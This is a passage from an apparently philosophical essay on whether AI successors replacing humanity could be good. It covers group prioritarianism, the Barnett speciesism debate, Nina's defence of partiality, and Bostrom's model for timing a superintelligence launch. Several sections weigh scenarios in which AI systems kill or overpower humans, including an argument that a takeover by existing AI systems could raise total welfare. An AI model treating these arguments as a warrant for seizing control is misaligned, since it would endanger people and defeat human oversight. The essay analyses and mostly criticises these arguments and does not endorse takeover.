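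Suppose a given quantity of resources produces 1,000 times as much welfare for supers as for humans. If humans get *x* per cent of all resources and supers get *y* per cent, then under the square-root version of the view we should maximise √(1,000*y*) + √*x*. The best division gives supers 1,000 times as much as humans, which leaves humans with about 0.1 per cent.

With a logarithm, the best division gives each group half. The logarithm of 1,000*y* is the logarithm of 1,000 plus the logarithm of *y*, so the supers' greater efficiency only adds a constant, which doesn't affect the best division. Hong gives no argument for preferring one function to the other, though the choice changes humanity's share by a factor of 500.

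The square-root version also protects humanity less than its 0.1 per cent suggests:

| Human share of resources | Value from supers | Value from humans | Total value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 316.23 | 0 | 316.23 |
| 0.1% | 316.07 | 0.32 | 316.39 |
| 1% | 314.64 | 1 | 315.64 |
| 50% | 223.61 | 7.07 | 230.68 |

On this version, replacing humanity entirely would lose only about 0.05 per cent of the best attainable value. A world with no humans is better than one in which humans keep more than about 0.4 per cent of the resources, so if humans insisted on keeping 1 per cent, it would be better to replace them. The logarithm avoids this result because the value of the human term falls without limit as human welfare approaches zero. No amount of happiness among AI systems could then make up for the absence of humans, which many people will find too strong in the other direction.

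The choice of groups matters even more. If every individual is a separate group, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if humans and supers form a single group, it ranks worlds as the total view does. Both favour replacement. Hong suggests as a rule of thumb that groups matter when the difference between them helps to explain a large gap in welfare, which puts humans and supers in different groups. But the rule might also put everyone with exactly Bob's level of welfare in a group, and nobody thinks Bob deserves extra resources for being the only person at that level. Hong therefore adds that we have to test proposed groups against our judgements about who should get what.

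He compares this to David Lewis's theory of statements about what would have happened. The theory relies on similarity between possible worlds, and we work out which similarities matter partly from the statements we already accept. The method is reasonable for people who share most of their judgements. It cannot help much against a successionist who thinks the difference between humans and AI systems is as irrelevant as the first letter of someone's surname, because the successionist's judgement would count as evidence too.

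Supers may also form more than one group. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. Suppose there are 999 such kinds, all equally efficient. With the logarithm, humanity and each of these kinds would get an equal share of resources, so humanity's share would fall from half to 0.1 per cent. With the square root, it would be only about 0.0001 per cent.

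Hong has a partial defence. He holds that worlds with different groups are incomparable, so creating new groups never makes the world better. Without this rule, a society could improve itself by slightly oppressing bald people to make them a separate group, because the square roots of two totals of about 500 units add up to more than the square root of 1,000. He recognises that the rule has the ugly consequence that creating an oppressed group doesn't make the world worse either. He also thinks we couldn't make each new super a separate group without treating each one completely differently in society. But the 999 kinds need only differ in how they are built, and once they exist, the rule no longer stops them from claiming a share.

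Another of Hong's cases shows how far the view can depart from helping the badly off. A few royals live extremely well, and an astronomical number of other people have lives barely worth living. If the masses have more total welfare than the royals, the view can favour creating one more royal with a merely acceptable life over doubling the welfare of everyone in the masses. Hong considers other ways of measuring a group's welfare, but also says we might accept the result. Humans are the few compared with insects and the masses compared with supers, so a rule that always favoured the few could be disastrous for us, as could one that always favoured the masses.

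### How humanity ends

The verdicts in the first table leave out what happens to humans, which matters to nearly everyone. A future of flourishing AI systems might begin with a massacre or with a last human generation that lives out its life in comfort, or humans might share the world with AI systems indefinitely.

Suppose the lives of people alive today are worth 50 billion units if AI systems kill them, and 100 billion if they die out peacefully or coexist with AI systems that do most of the work. If they coexist, humans keep 1 per cent of the resources. As before, the resources that would support a trillion later humans could instead support ten trillion AI systems.

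| Route | People alive now | Later humans | Later AI systems | Total view |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI systems kill everyone | 400 | 0 | 930,500 | 930,900 |
| Humans die out peacefully | 800 | 0 | 930,500 | 931,300 |
| Humans and AI systems coexist | 800 | 930.5 | 921,195 | 922,925.5 |

A necessitarian considers only the first column of figures. For a necessitarian, killing everyone is terrible because it scores 400, compared with 760 in Human Future. But dying out peacefully is as good as coexisting, and both are better than Human Future because each living person gains five units.

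On the total view, the killing reduces the value of the future by less than a twentieth of one per cent. The view ranks killing everyone above coexistence on these terms, because the later humans use resources that would produce ten times as much welfare for AI systems. The ranking reverses if the human share of resources falls below about 0.048 per cent. A utilitarian can still object that anyone planning such a massacre would probably be mistaken about the welfare of the successors.

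Both the woman and the engineer can consider how the change happens. A world is a complete history, so they can rank a world in which AI systems murdered their makers differently from one in which the systems nursed the last humans through old age. The woman may rank coexistence first and the massacre last, below Nothing Left. The engineer may also refuse to want intelligence if it requires the massacre, although a ranking based on intelligence alone would give no grounds for refusing.

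Group prioritarianism separates these cases differently. Hong observes that we can no longer bring about a world that has only ever contained supers, because humans already exist. Humanity is therefore a group in every world we can choose, rather like a necessary person. Once supers exist, a world shared with them can be better than one in which they replace us. But a world with humans alone is incomparable with both, so the theory does not rank Human Future above AI Flourishing.

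Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. On the total view, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as the best outcome. They think ordinary humans could also find it more than 90 per cent as desirable as keeping everything, because AI could make the future so rich that 0.01 per cent would still be a vast amount. Hong's square-root formula gives humans the same share if super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient as humans, though the match is a coincidence. AI Frontiers objects that humans would live in a "terrarium", and that utilitarians who could not secure the compromise would probably choose the AI systems.

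Part of this objection concerns control rather than wealth. Humans with 0.01 per cent of the resources would be vastly outnumbered, and they would keep their share only as long as more powerful beings respected it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement. They also ask whether it would be objectionable to engineer minds to consent to it.

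### AI systems that will exist either way

The definition of a necessary person does not require a human body. If some AI systems are welfare subjects and will exist whichever option we choose, a necessitarian has to count their welfare in full. Shulman and Bostrom write that the complications from person-affecting principles "drop away" once super-beneficiaries exist.

Suppose there are 20 billion such systems alongside eight billion humans. If AI systems seized control, each human's lifetime welfare would fall from 95 to 50 and each AI system's would rise from 60 to 80. The humans would lose 360 billion units and the AI systems would gain 400 billion. A necessitarian who adds up welfare must favour the takeover, even though it kills everyone the view seemed to protect. If the new rulers mistreated the other AI systems, as in Shulman's example of the mining robots, the takeover could easily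 lower total welfare instead. Someone could also hold that killing people violates their rights whatever the effect on total welfare, but such rights would also protect the AI systems from us.

Necessary AI systems are harder to identify than necessary people. A system already running when we choose is clearly necessary. One that a company plans to train next year may not be, because a change of policy could alter the training data and perhaps produce a different individual, much as a change of transport policy alters who is born. Copying a running system raises the question about Anna again, and if every copy counts fully, most necessary beings could soon be artificial.

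Existing AI systems could have very large claims even without being copied. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind that starts out slow can itself benefit from faster hardware. If a necessary AI system ran 1,000 times faster for 70 years, it would gain almost 70,000 subjective years of life. If those years are as good as human ones, a necessitarian who adds up welfare would have to rank this speedup above giving 70 more years to each of 990 children.

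## The dispute over whether preferring human survival is a bias

The woman of seventy prefers Human Future to AI Flourishing, although the AI systems in AI Flourishing have ten times the total welfare. Some people would call her preference *speciesist*, meaning that it favours a group merely because of its members' species. Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015, when Musk disagreed with him about letting digital minds take over.

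Matthew Barnett developed the accusation into an argument in essays from 2024 and 2025, written mainly for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. He describes his own ethics as combining attachment to particular living people with a broader utilitarian concern for well-being. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he lists ideas that make him more optimistic about AI and less likely to support heavy regulation of it. He criticizes people who defend slowing AI down on utilitarian grounds but who, he suspects, are relying on something else. He doesn't claim that everyone should be a utilitarian.

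### Barnett's argument

The usual argument for delaying AI is that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, whereas a delay would only postpone a good future by a little. AI might cause such a catastrophe, and slower development would give researchers more time for *alignment*, the work of making AI systems share or serve human preferences. On this view, even a small reduction in the risk would justify a long delay.

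Barnett thinks this reasoning works for an asteroid but not for AI. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nobody to build a later civilisation, whereas AI systems that killed or overpowered humanity would probably build one. The value lost in the takeover would depend on how much that civilisation was worth. An impartial utilitarian gives no weight to species or to what a mind is made of, and so needs evidence that AI successors would be worth less than human ones. Barnett has found little such evidence in the writing of people who favour delay, and he infers that they care about preserving the human species as a category.

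The first part of this is right on the total view. The asteroid takes us from Human Future to Nothing Left, whereas a takeover might lead to AI Flourishing or Disneyland, which differ enormously in welfare. Barnett also accepts that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay by arguing that AI systems will lack morally relevant consciousness, or that misaligned ones will cause immense suffering.

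Barnett's inference about motives is weaker. One commenter pointed out that many people who worry about AI expect the far future to contain emulated humans, so they can't be attached to human genes. Barnett answered that they have only widened "species" to include faithful digital copies. A commenter on *A reflection on the posts I have written* interprets survey results as showing that effective altruists who strongly prioritise AI risk are "not so hostile to digital minds". People can care about digital minds and still not want them to replace us, but the results don't suggest that people worry about AI because they think only humans matter.

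Barnett calls human extinction a devastating tragedy because eight billion people would die. That judgement must come mainly from his attachment to living people. On the total view alone, the deaths would matter very little if a large and happy AI civilisation followed.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of Barnett's critics think AI successors would be worse than he supposes, and others would prefer humans no matter how good the successors were. To separate these disagreements, suppose we knew exactly what the successors would be like. Suppose also that a human civilisation and an AI one would be equally large, that any welfare in them would be equally high, and that people alive today would fare the same either way.

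| What the AI successors are like | Impartial utilitarian | Someone guided by the values she would endorse on reflection | Someone partial to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, and they care about much the same things as we do | indifferent | close to indifferent | prefers humans |
| Happy, but they care about nothing we value except their own happiness | indifferent | prefers humans | prefers humans |
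| Without welfare | prefers humans | prefers humans | prefers humans |

Evidence about AI systems could change the utilitarian's answer and the reflective person's, but not the answer of someone who is partial to humans. The charge of speciesism is clearest in the first row, where the two futures differ only in species.

A commenter on Barnett's 2024 essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, takes roughly the position in the middle column. The commenter cares about which preferences one would endorse on reflection, and sees moderate reason to expect that other humans who reflect will reach similar ones. That is a reason to favour humans, but it would weaken if AI systems turned out to reflect as humans do.

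### What AI successors might want

People often picture an unaligned AI as a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary system that turns everything it can into paperclips. Barnett replies that even such a system might be conscious and enjoy making them. Utilitarians count the satisfaction a person gets from a luxury wristwatch, and wanting a watch isn't obviously worthier than wanting a paperclip. Real systems will probably be less strange, because developers train them largely on human data, which is full of ideas about what is valuable.

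He also doubts that consciousness is rare. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was an extremely primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If both are conscious, consciousness probably evolved more than once. This is some evidence that very different nervous systems can support consciousness, but octopuses are living animals, so it is weaker evidence about computers. Whether moral consideration depends on consciousness is also an open question. In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Mogensen argued that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

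The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, is less hopeful about the goals of such systems. He thinks people who welcome AI successors are imagining something like children, but that a corporation would be an equally accurate comparison. For example, an automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe, maximising its version of profit.

Barnett replies that humans set a low standard. Few people are total utilitarians. When we create conscious beings, we often do so to use them, as with animals raised for meat. We also protect wild habitats that a utilitarian might prefer to transform. AI systems that cared less about nature could build data centres on protected land and fill them with happy minds. So systems that don't share our preferences could produce more welfare than systems that do. The commenter who emphasised reflection was more optimistic about humans. He or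 she noted that the richest people devote a large share of their wealth to what they claim is altruism, and guessed that the share will grow.

All this is guesswork, but one reply relies on a detail in Barnett's own argument, that the AI systems in question have taken control of civilisation by force. One commenter expects such systems to be among the less worthy successors, and thinks a society that deliberated carefully could design much better ones. So we shouldn't judge systems that seize control by the average of all the AI systems people might build. Barnett could answer that many human societies also began in conquest and later became decent, though that depended on people who could change their minds.

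### Whether ignorance makes the futures equal

Barnett thinks we should suspend judgement because we have so little evidence, and an AI civilisation could be worth far more or far less than a human one. A critic objected that "AI civilization has comparable moral value to human civilization" is a very strong claim, and that Barnett can't shift the burden of proof by calling doubters speciesist. The critic thought we should be very uncertain about the ratio between the two values, and about whether AI systems have any moral value at all.

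A utilitarian who is unsure whether AI systems would be conscious could still strongly favour either future, depending on their guess about how many AI systems there would be. Suppose the human future is worth 1, and there is a one-half chance that AI systems have no welfare, which would make their future worth 0. The two futures are then worth the same on average only if the AI future is worth 2 when AI systems do have welfare. If it would be worth 10, because there would be ten times as many AI systems as humans, the average is 5.

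Ignorance can also be a reason to wait. One commenter argued that if we need to study the goals of AI systems before we can compare the futures, we should put off our replacement until we have done so. We could still hand over control later, but we couldn't undo our extinction. Suppose the human future is worth 1 and the AI future is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0. If we choose now, either choice is worth 1 on average. If we could find out first, we would choose the AI future only when it is worth 2, which would raise the average to 1.5.

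Barnett replies that delay would mainly make AI systems more likely to serve human interests, so humans would keep control even if AI systems would make better use of the future. Waiting would then still be worth 1. If humans would step aside in half the cases where the AI future is better, waiting would be worth 1.25. So the utilitarian case for delay depends partly on whether people would act on what they learned. Barnett doubts that a 51 per cent chance of being right is enough to commit us to a pause, though it wouldn't be enough to commit us to acceleration either. He gives more weight to the known harms of delay, and has estimated how many living people might die waiting for medicine that AI could provide.

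### A preference that needs no impartial warrant

The critic who asked for error bars also agreed, in effect, with Barnett about the preference but disagreed that it needed defending. This person's utility function gives significant weight to human civilisation continuing, rather than an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Evidence that AI systems would be happier doesn't show that this ranking is mistaken.

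Several people accused Barnett of assuming *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone wants. They said he draws a line too, since he gives no weight to rocks and plants, and asked why a line around sentience or preferences is less arbitrary than one around humans. Barnett says he isn't a moral realist. He sees himself as applying standard utilitarianism, and grants that it is also arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral point of view.

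The two sides disagree less about metaethics than they seem to, since neither thinks that what we should value is a fact independent of us. They disagree about what to care about, and about whether someone who favours humans can claim to be an impartial utilitarian. Barnett recognises that his argument doesn't apply to someone who openly admits the preference, but that person can no longer tell a total utilitarian that preserving humanity is impartially best. Even if moral realism were true, it wouldn't settle the dispute in Barnett's favour, because one of the moral facts might be that humanity has final value, as Frick believes.

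Another defence appeals to the preferences of people who already exist. AI systems that don't exist yet have no preferences, so failing to create them frustrates nobody. A commenter compares us to a couple deciding whether to have a baby or get a robot. Neither the baby nor the robot would lose anything by never existing, but the couple strongly want the baby, and their preference decides the question. On this view, humanity should continue because living people want it to, whether or not humans are worth more than machines.

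A second commenter replied that somebody will exist in either future, so we should ask which one will contain more frustrated preferences. The first answered that we could also create nobody. That is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, because a couple's wish for a baby wouldn't be enough to justify having one who was likely to be miserable. The wishes of existing people can decide between futures only when the people or machines in them would have good lives.

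Barnett also argues that if we care about what living people want, we have to ask how much they want humanity to last compared with other things, such as living longer themselves. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, he says that almost every test he can think of seems to falsify the claim that people care strongly about humanity's long-term future. For instance, most people save very little for anyone beyond their own children. But one household's savings hardly affect whether humanity survives, so someone could care a great deal and still spend the money on their own household. A better test would be a vote on whether to accept a much higher risk of extinction in exchange for a few extra years of life. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, Americans gave low priority to preventing extinction, which gives Barnett some support, although they may have thought extinction unlikely.

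### A hundred good years or two terrible ones

Barnett also offers a thought experiment. In Scenario A, everyone alive lives another 100 years in utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens colonise the world. In Scenario B, everyone lives two more hellish years and dies in pain, after which a completely different set of biological humans replaces them. Barnett suspects most people would choose A, even though humanity goes extinct in it. He concludes that avoiding extinction is probably nowhere near the main thing people care about.

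He is probably right about what they would choose. But the scenarios change two things together:

| | Aliens follow | New humans follow |
|---|---|---|
| 100 good years for the living | Scenario A | not offered |
| Two terrible years for the living | not offered | Scenario B |

A person who chooses A over B may care only about the living, or may care about human survival but not enough to accept 98 fewer years and a painful death. Her choice shows that she doesn't think human survival outweighs everything else, but hardly anyone thinks that. To find out whether she prefers human successors, we should offer 100 good years in both cases and vary only who comes afterwards. We could then shorten the lives of the living in the case with human successors until she changes her mind. If she would give up five of her hundred years but not twenty, she does prefer human successors, but only to a limited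 extent.

The new humans in B are an odd choice for the test as well. They appear after everyone else has died, so no earlier human has raised or taught them. Someone who wants her own culture to continue might see little reason to prefer them to the aliens. The aliens also inherit an empty planet without killing anyone, and Barnett acknowledges that the case doesn't apply directly to AI.

### Generations and North Americans

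Barnett uses the word "shumanity" for the humans alive now. Ordinarily, they will all die and people with different values will take their place. He considers the disappearance of their individual values a major loss, but notes that we accept it in every generation. It isn't obvious to him that replacement by AI systems would be much worse, since in both cases something new continues some form of value.

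The comparison with ordinary generational change shows that losing particular people and their outlooks can't be what makes replacement by AI uniquely bad, but it leaves out how they are lost. A takeover would kill the young along with the old, all at once and against their will. Human generations also overlap, so people know and love some of those who will replace them.

Humans pass on many of their values to later generations. One critic thinks shared genetics and culture will keep later humans close to our values much more reliably than anything is likely to do for AI systems. Barnett isn't sure, because our data and training methods will shape the AI systems that actually exist.

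Suppose each human generation keeps nine tenths of the values of the one before. The seventh generation from now would share about 48 per cent of our values, and the thirtieth about 4 per cent. AI systems that started with half of our values and never changed would be closer to us than our own descendants from the seventh generation on. If the AI systems' values drifted at the same rate as ours, our descendants would always share more of our values than the AI systems did. Nobody knows the real rates, and values don't come in countable units. But anyone who prefers human successors *because* they would resemble us has to worry about drift among humans too. The resemblance between humans now and their descendants is much better evidence about values in the next century than over the next million years.

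The same critic thinks we have obligations to future generations, partly because we inherited so much from earlier ones, and that we therefore have no right to trade away our descendants' influence. But the critic also thinks we owe far less to very distant generations. A necessitarian would ask whom we would be wronging, because most of those descendants would never exist if AI systems replaced us.

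Another of Barnett's tests is to replace "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments and see whether they still sound reasonable. "The world will be worse if people without North American values control it" sounds like prejudice. The test helps identify anyone who thinks values are better just because a certain group holds them.

But the substitution changes more than the name of the group. People elsewhere already exist, have a right to govern themselves, and share most of what North Americans value, so the sentence about North American values is insulting and mostly false. The AI systems may share much less of what humans value. If we replace "human values" with "concern about suffering", the sentence says that the world will be worse if beings without concern about suffering control it, which doesn't sound prejudiced. A critic who uses "human values" as shorthand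 for particular things worth caring about can therefore pass the test by naming them.

Barnett also compares concern for the species to that of a nationalist who values the nation's survival above the welfare of everyone in it. The comparison fits someone who would impose any sacrifice on the living to preserve humanity, but not the woman of seventy, who would give up five points of her own for Continuation. She is more like someone who would pay a small tax to save an endangered language.

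### Partiality towards one's own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist*, a forum writer named Nina defends this partiality. She agrees that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, but she opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind. She also prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and she wouldn't sterilise or kill her family to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. She doesn't expect others to prefer her family, but she expects them to want the right to prefer their own and to share her wish that humanity continue.

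The example is persuasive partly because sterilising or killing Nina's relatives would wrong them, which any person-affecting view condemns without appealing to partiality. If they all instead decided not to have children and left the family house to kinder strangers, Nina might be sad, but it would be harder to say that anyone had done something wrong. If they adopted children, most of us would say that the family had continued, even without any shared genes. Family feeling may depend more on raising and loving someone than on ancestry, in which case it could extend to some AI systems.

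Nina accepts very gradual change if each generation grows out of the last and endorses the next. She contrasts the evolution of chimps into humans with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. Nina objects to this takeover however good the llamas are. She might accept a simulation in which uploaded copies of her family evolved at enormous speed, provided that the simulation was accurate and every life in it was real. She is unsure about editing herself gene by gene into her own remote descendant, but leans towards accepting it if she could reflect on each step. She therefore ranks whole histories, including how the successors come about.

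Her condition of endorsement leaves unclear whether the earlier or the later self must approve. One commenter recalls changing between 2010 and 2025 in ways that the earlier self would have found horrifying and the later self fully endorses. If the later self's approval is enough, almost any change could qualify, since AI successors might be delighted with the events that produced them. If the earlier self must approve, much of ordinary growing up would fail the test. Perhaps Nina could require approval at each small step from someone who understands what the step involves, but a long series of acceptable steps might still lead to an outcome she would hate.

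Other commenters challenged the preference itself. Nina calls it hardwired, and one replied that he also has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. Someone answered that we should resist that urge because it undermines our other aims, whereas partiality to humans needn't. But partiality to humans might undermine them too, because a world so full of humans that it had no room for sentient AI systems could contain less happiness and fewer kinds of experience, both of which the objector cares about. The objector isn't a successionist, and wants a future with many humans and many kinds of AI.

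Another, more reassuring reply was that a properly aligned AI would replace us only if that were the right thing to do, which seems unlikely. This didn't reassure Nina, who sees no reason why the right thing to do should match her wish to have descendants. Another commenter thought her worry reasonable, because most humans might decide on reflection that having a child without genetic or other enhancements was a form of abuse, and an AI that served humanity's considered wishes might then forbid it. Partiality to one's own kind can therefore conflict with what other humans want as well as with what AI systems want.

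### The case for successors

An argument for replacing humanity is weak if it appeals only to intelligence, since a more intelligent world could still contain no one who experiences anything. Rich Sutton's claim that extinction would be acceptable if we were holding the universe back is open to this objection until he says what would make the universe better. A stronger case would describe successors who are happier than we are, treat one another better and deserve more love. The commenter who wanted many kinds of AI thinks we might create such beings, but would want to meet them before accepting them as successors, to see whether they inspired the same joy as a child at play. This is a sensible condition, but a sudden takeover would make it impossible to satisfy.

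Mind Matters (2026), in an article hostile to accelerationism, quotes a more sweeping version of the argument from Lê's June 2026 essay "The no-human future". Lê presents accelerationism as a criticism of human narcissism, saying that we all die and none of our values will ever truly survive, yet we keep believing that the universe revolves around us. But the woman of seventy doesn't have to believe that the universe revolves around her. People know that their grandchildren will die too, and still want them to be born. And if no values survive, the values of AI systems won't either, so the point gives us no reason to prefer the AI systems' values.

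*The Memetics of AI Successionism* attributes the appeal of successionist ideas to the relief they give. Thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and a story in which our replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable eases the pain. If so, we should expect these ideas to spread whether or not they are true. This gives successionists a reason to check their arguments, but it doesn't refute them. Successionists can also make a similar argument about the preference for human survival, since evolution would probably have given us a preference for our own kind whether or not humans were the best possible inheritors of the future.

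*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* poses a dilemma for people like Nina. If they say what makes a world valuable, AI systems may turn out to have more of it than humans do, and the formal argument for replacement can begin. If they say instead that everyone should pursue their own desires, succession will predictably follow, because AI researchers will get the powerful systems they want, and those systems will then take over the universe as they themselves want. This could even happen gradually, without anyone violating property rights.

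Frick could accept the first half of the dilemma without accepting replacement, because he thinks humanity itself has final value. The mistake in the second half is to treat a prediction about who will win as a reason to let them win. If the woman of seventy wants humanity to last, she has a reason to vote against the researchers' project and to persuade others to do the same. But if she claims only a preference, she has to outvote the researchers or appeal to something they already care about, such as their own children.

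## When to launch superintelligence, judged for people alive today

AI researchers could say they want superintelligence partly for the sake of their children and everyone else now alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to work out how strong this reason is. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now living will be dead within a century. A superintelligence that served human interests might cure their diseases and reverse ageing, but one that didn't might kill them all. Bostrom compares a launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He thinks the more common comparison, with Russian roulette, is misleading, because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas people alive today would still face death without a launch.

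The paper takes what Bostrom calls a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. This is presentism, or close to it. He leaves the impersonal analysis to later work, which he says "might never get done". He also sets aside questions he calls "arcane", such as whether digital minds have moral status, whether aliens exist, and whether we live in a simulation. AI Flourishing and Disneyland therefore count for nothing in his models. When readers on the forum LessWrong objected to this perspective, he replied that he wouldn't argue it was the correct one. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, and that it helps to examine one component at a time.

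### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's first model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. (Global life expectancy at birth is about 73, and the median age is a little over 30.) After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant risk, life expectancy is about 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007).

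Let *x* be the probability that launching now kills everyone at once. Expected remaining life is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if *x* is below about 97 per cent. The general condition also allows for the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual risks of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6 per cent.

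The limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom calls that figure conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents or let people store backup copies of their minds. But he considers a case in which ageing continues and people gain only 20 years, for a total of 60. The limit is then 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life is twice as good.

Most people would refuse a 96 per cent chance of dying tomorrow in return for a 4 per cent chance of living 1,400 years, and they could do so without considering future generations. They may care less about distant years, for which Bostrom's middle setting is a discount of 3 per cent a year. At that rate, an expected 40 years is worth about 18 years lived now, and an expected 1,400 is worth only about 33. They may also dislike gambling with their lives. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or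 die immediately, although their life expectancy would be the same either way. Bostrom represents this by letting each further year add a little less value, so that a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much.

| Assumptions | Risk below which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---:|
| 1,400 years, every year counts equally | 97% |
| 60 years, every year counts equally | 33% |
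| 1,400 years, risk aversion | 93% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discounting | 44% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discounting, life twice as good | 72% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discounting, life twice as good, risk aversion | 61% |

Bostrom gives the first two limits, and the others follow from his formulas. So an ordinary amount of impatience more than halves the headline figure. He told a critic that calling a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading, because the first model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy.

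### How long to wait

We could also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Bostrom's second model assumes that the probability of catastrophe falls by a fixed fraction each year, while people go on dying at the old rate until the launch. If every year of life counts equally, the best time to launch is when the probability has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *r* is the speed of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate (about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year). The starting risk affects only how long it takes to reach this level. The table combines the levels this formula gives with waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

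| Fall in risk each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. When progress is very slow, people die while waiting for little extra safety. A long wait is unnecessary when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. A launch at the best time can still be extremely dangerous. A LessWrong commenter who programmed the model found that if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32 per cent.

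The same commenter worried that if the best choice under the model is to wait three years, it might still be to wait three years a year later, because the calculation always covers whoever is alive at the time. This doesn't happen in the simple model, because the risk falls during that year and the best wait becomes a year shorter. Bostrom sees a similar danger in politics. If the people who control the launch are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades, each new group may postpone it again.

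Discounting, a better life after the launch and risk aversion change the waiting times by only a few years if safety progress is reasonably fast. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, discounting at 3 per cent lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years, and adding risk aversion raises it to 8.4. The changes are much larger if progress is slow. When the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, discounting turns an immediate launch into a wait of 29 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent, and lengthens the wait from 14 years to 76 if it starts at 80 per cent. Discounting can also shorten the wait if life after the launch would be so much better that an impatient person would rather not delay it.

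Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then test the system and use it to help with their work. He expects the easy gains to run out after a year or so. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to get a system ready quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret programmes or become a permanent ban, and says his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

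One of his simplifications makes waiting look worse than it is. He assumes that everyone has a one-in-40 chance of dying each year, which means about 200 million of the eight billion people now alive would die in the first year. The actual figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Most of today's population will die later, as they grow old. If we use the actual death rate in the formula and assume that the risk of catastrophe falls by 10 per cent a year, launching immediately is best only if that risk is below about 6 per cent, rather than 19 per cent.

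Individuals differ even more. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the model assumes after a launch, so for now she loses no life expectancy by waiting. Someone with a 6 per cent chance of dying each year should want to launch once the risk from launching is down to 36 per cent. Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer earlier dates. If we give extra weight to people who are badly off, the best date for everyone together moves earlier.

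A medical breakthrough that didn't require superintelligence would instead favour a later launch. Bostrom says that if we were confident of a 90 per cent fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most of us would still be alive. Some critics complained that he discusses safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He answered that longevity medicine has advanced slowly so far, but that AI systems short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

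### Very long delays and a ten-year pause

Bostrom is better known for the impersonal side of this question. He summarises his paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) as showing that even very long delays in technological development can be best from an impersonal perspective if they lower existential risk. Suppose humanity's future would last a billion equally valuable years. A ten-million-year delay would remove one per cent of that future, so it would be worth accepting to reduce the risk of extinction by a little more than one percentage point. For people alive today, though, a delay that long would be equivalent to never launching superintelligence.

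The two papers count different people, so they don't contradict each other. The impersonal argument also doesn't require us to wait until the risk is zero, since something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs that background danger against the danger of the launch. It finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

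Barnett argues against delay by comparing deaths. He considers a ten-year pause during which 680 million people die, and supposes it cuts the risk of extinction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. One per cent of eight billion is 80 million, so the pause leads to more than eight times as many deaths among existing people as it can be expected to prevent.

One reply is that a pause may cut the risk by more. If it cut the risk from 20 per cent to 10, it would save 800 million existing people in expectation and be worthwhile even for a presentist. On these figures, a pause breaks even if it reduces the risk by 8.5 percentage points. A risk that starts at 2 per cent can't fall that far, so only someone who thinks AI is much more dangerous than Barnett supposes can make this reply.

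People on LessWrong also argued about whether imposing a pause would harm those who die during it. One side said that a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure harms nobody, whereas a factory that gives people cancer does. The other side answered that a government that forbids the research is more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. This could matter to someone who thinks harming people is worse than failing to help them. But launching a system that kills everyone would be a much clearer harm, so the distinction is more useful to those who want to wait.

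### What a count of life-years leaves out

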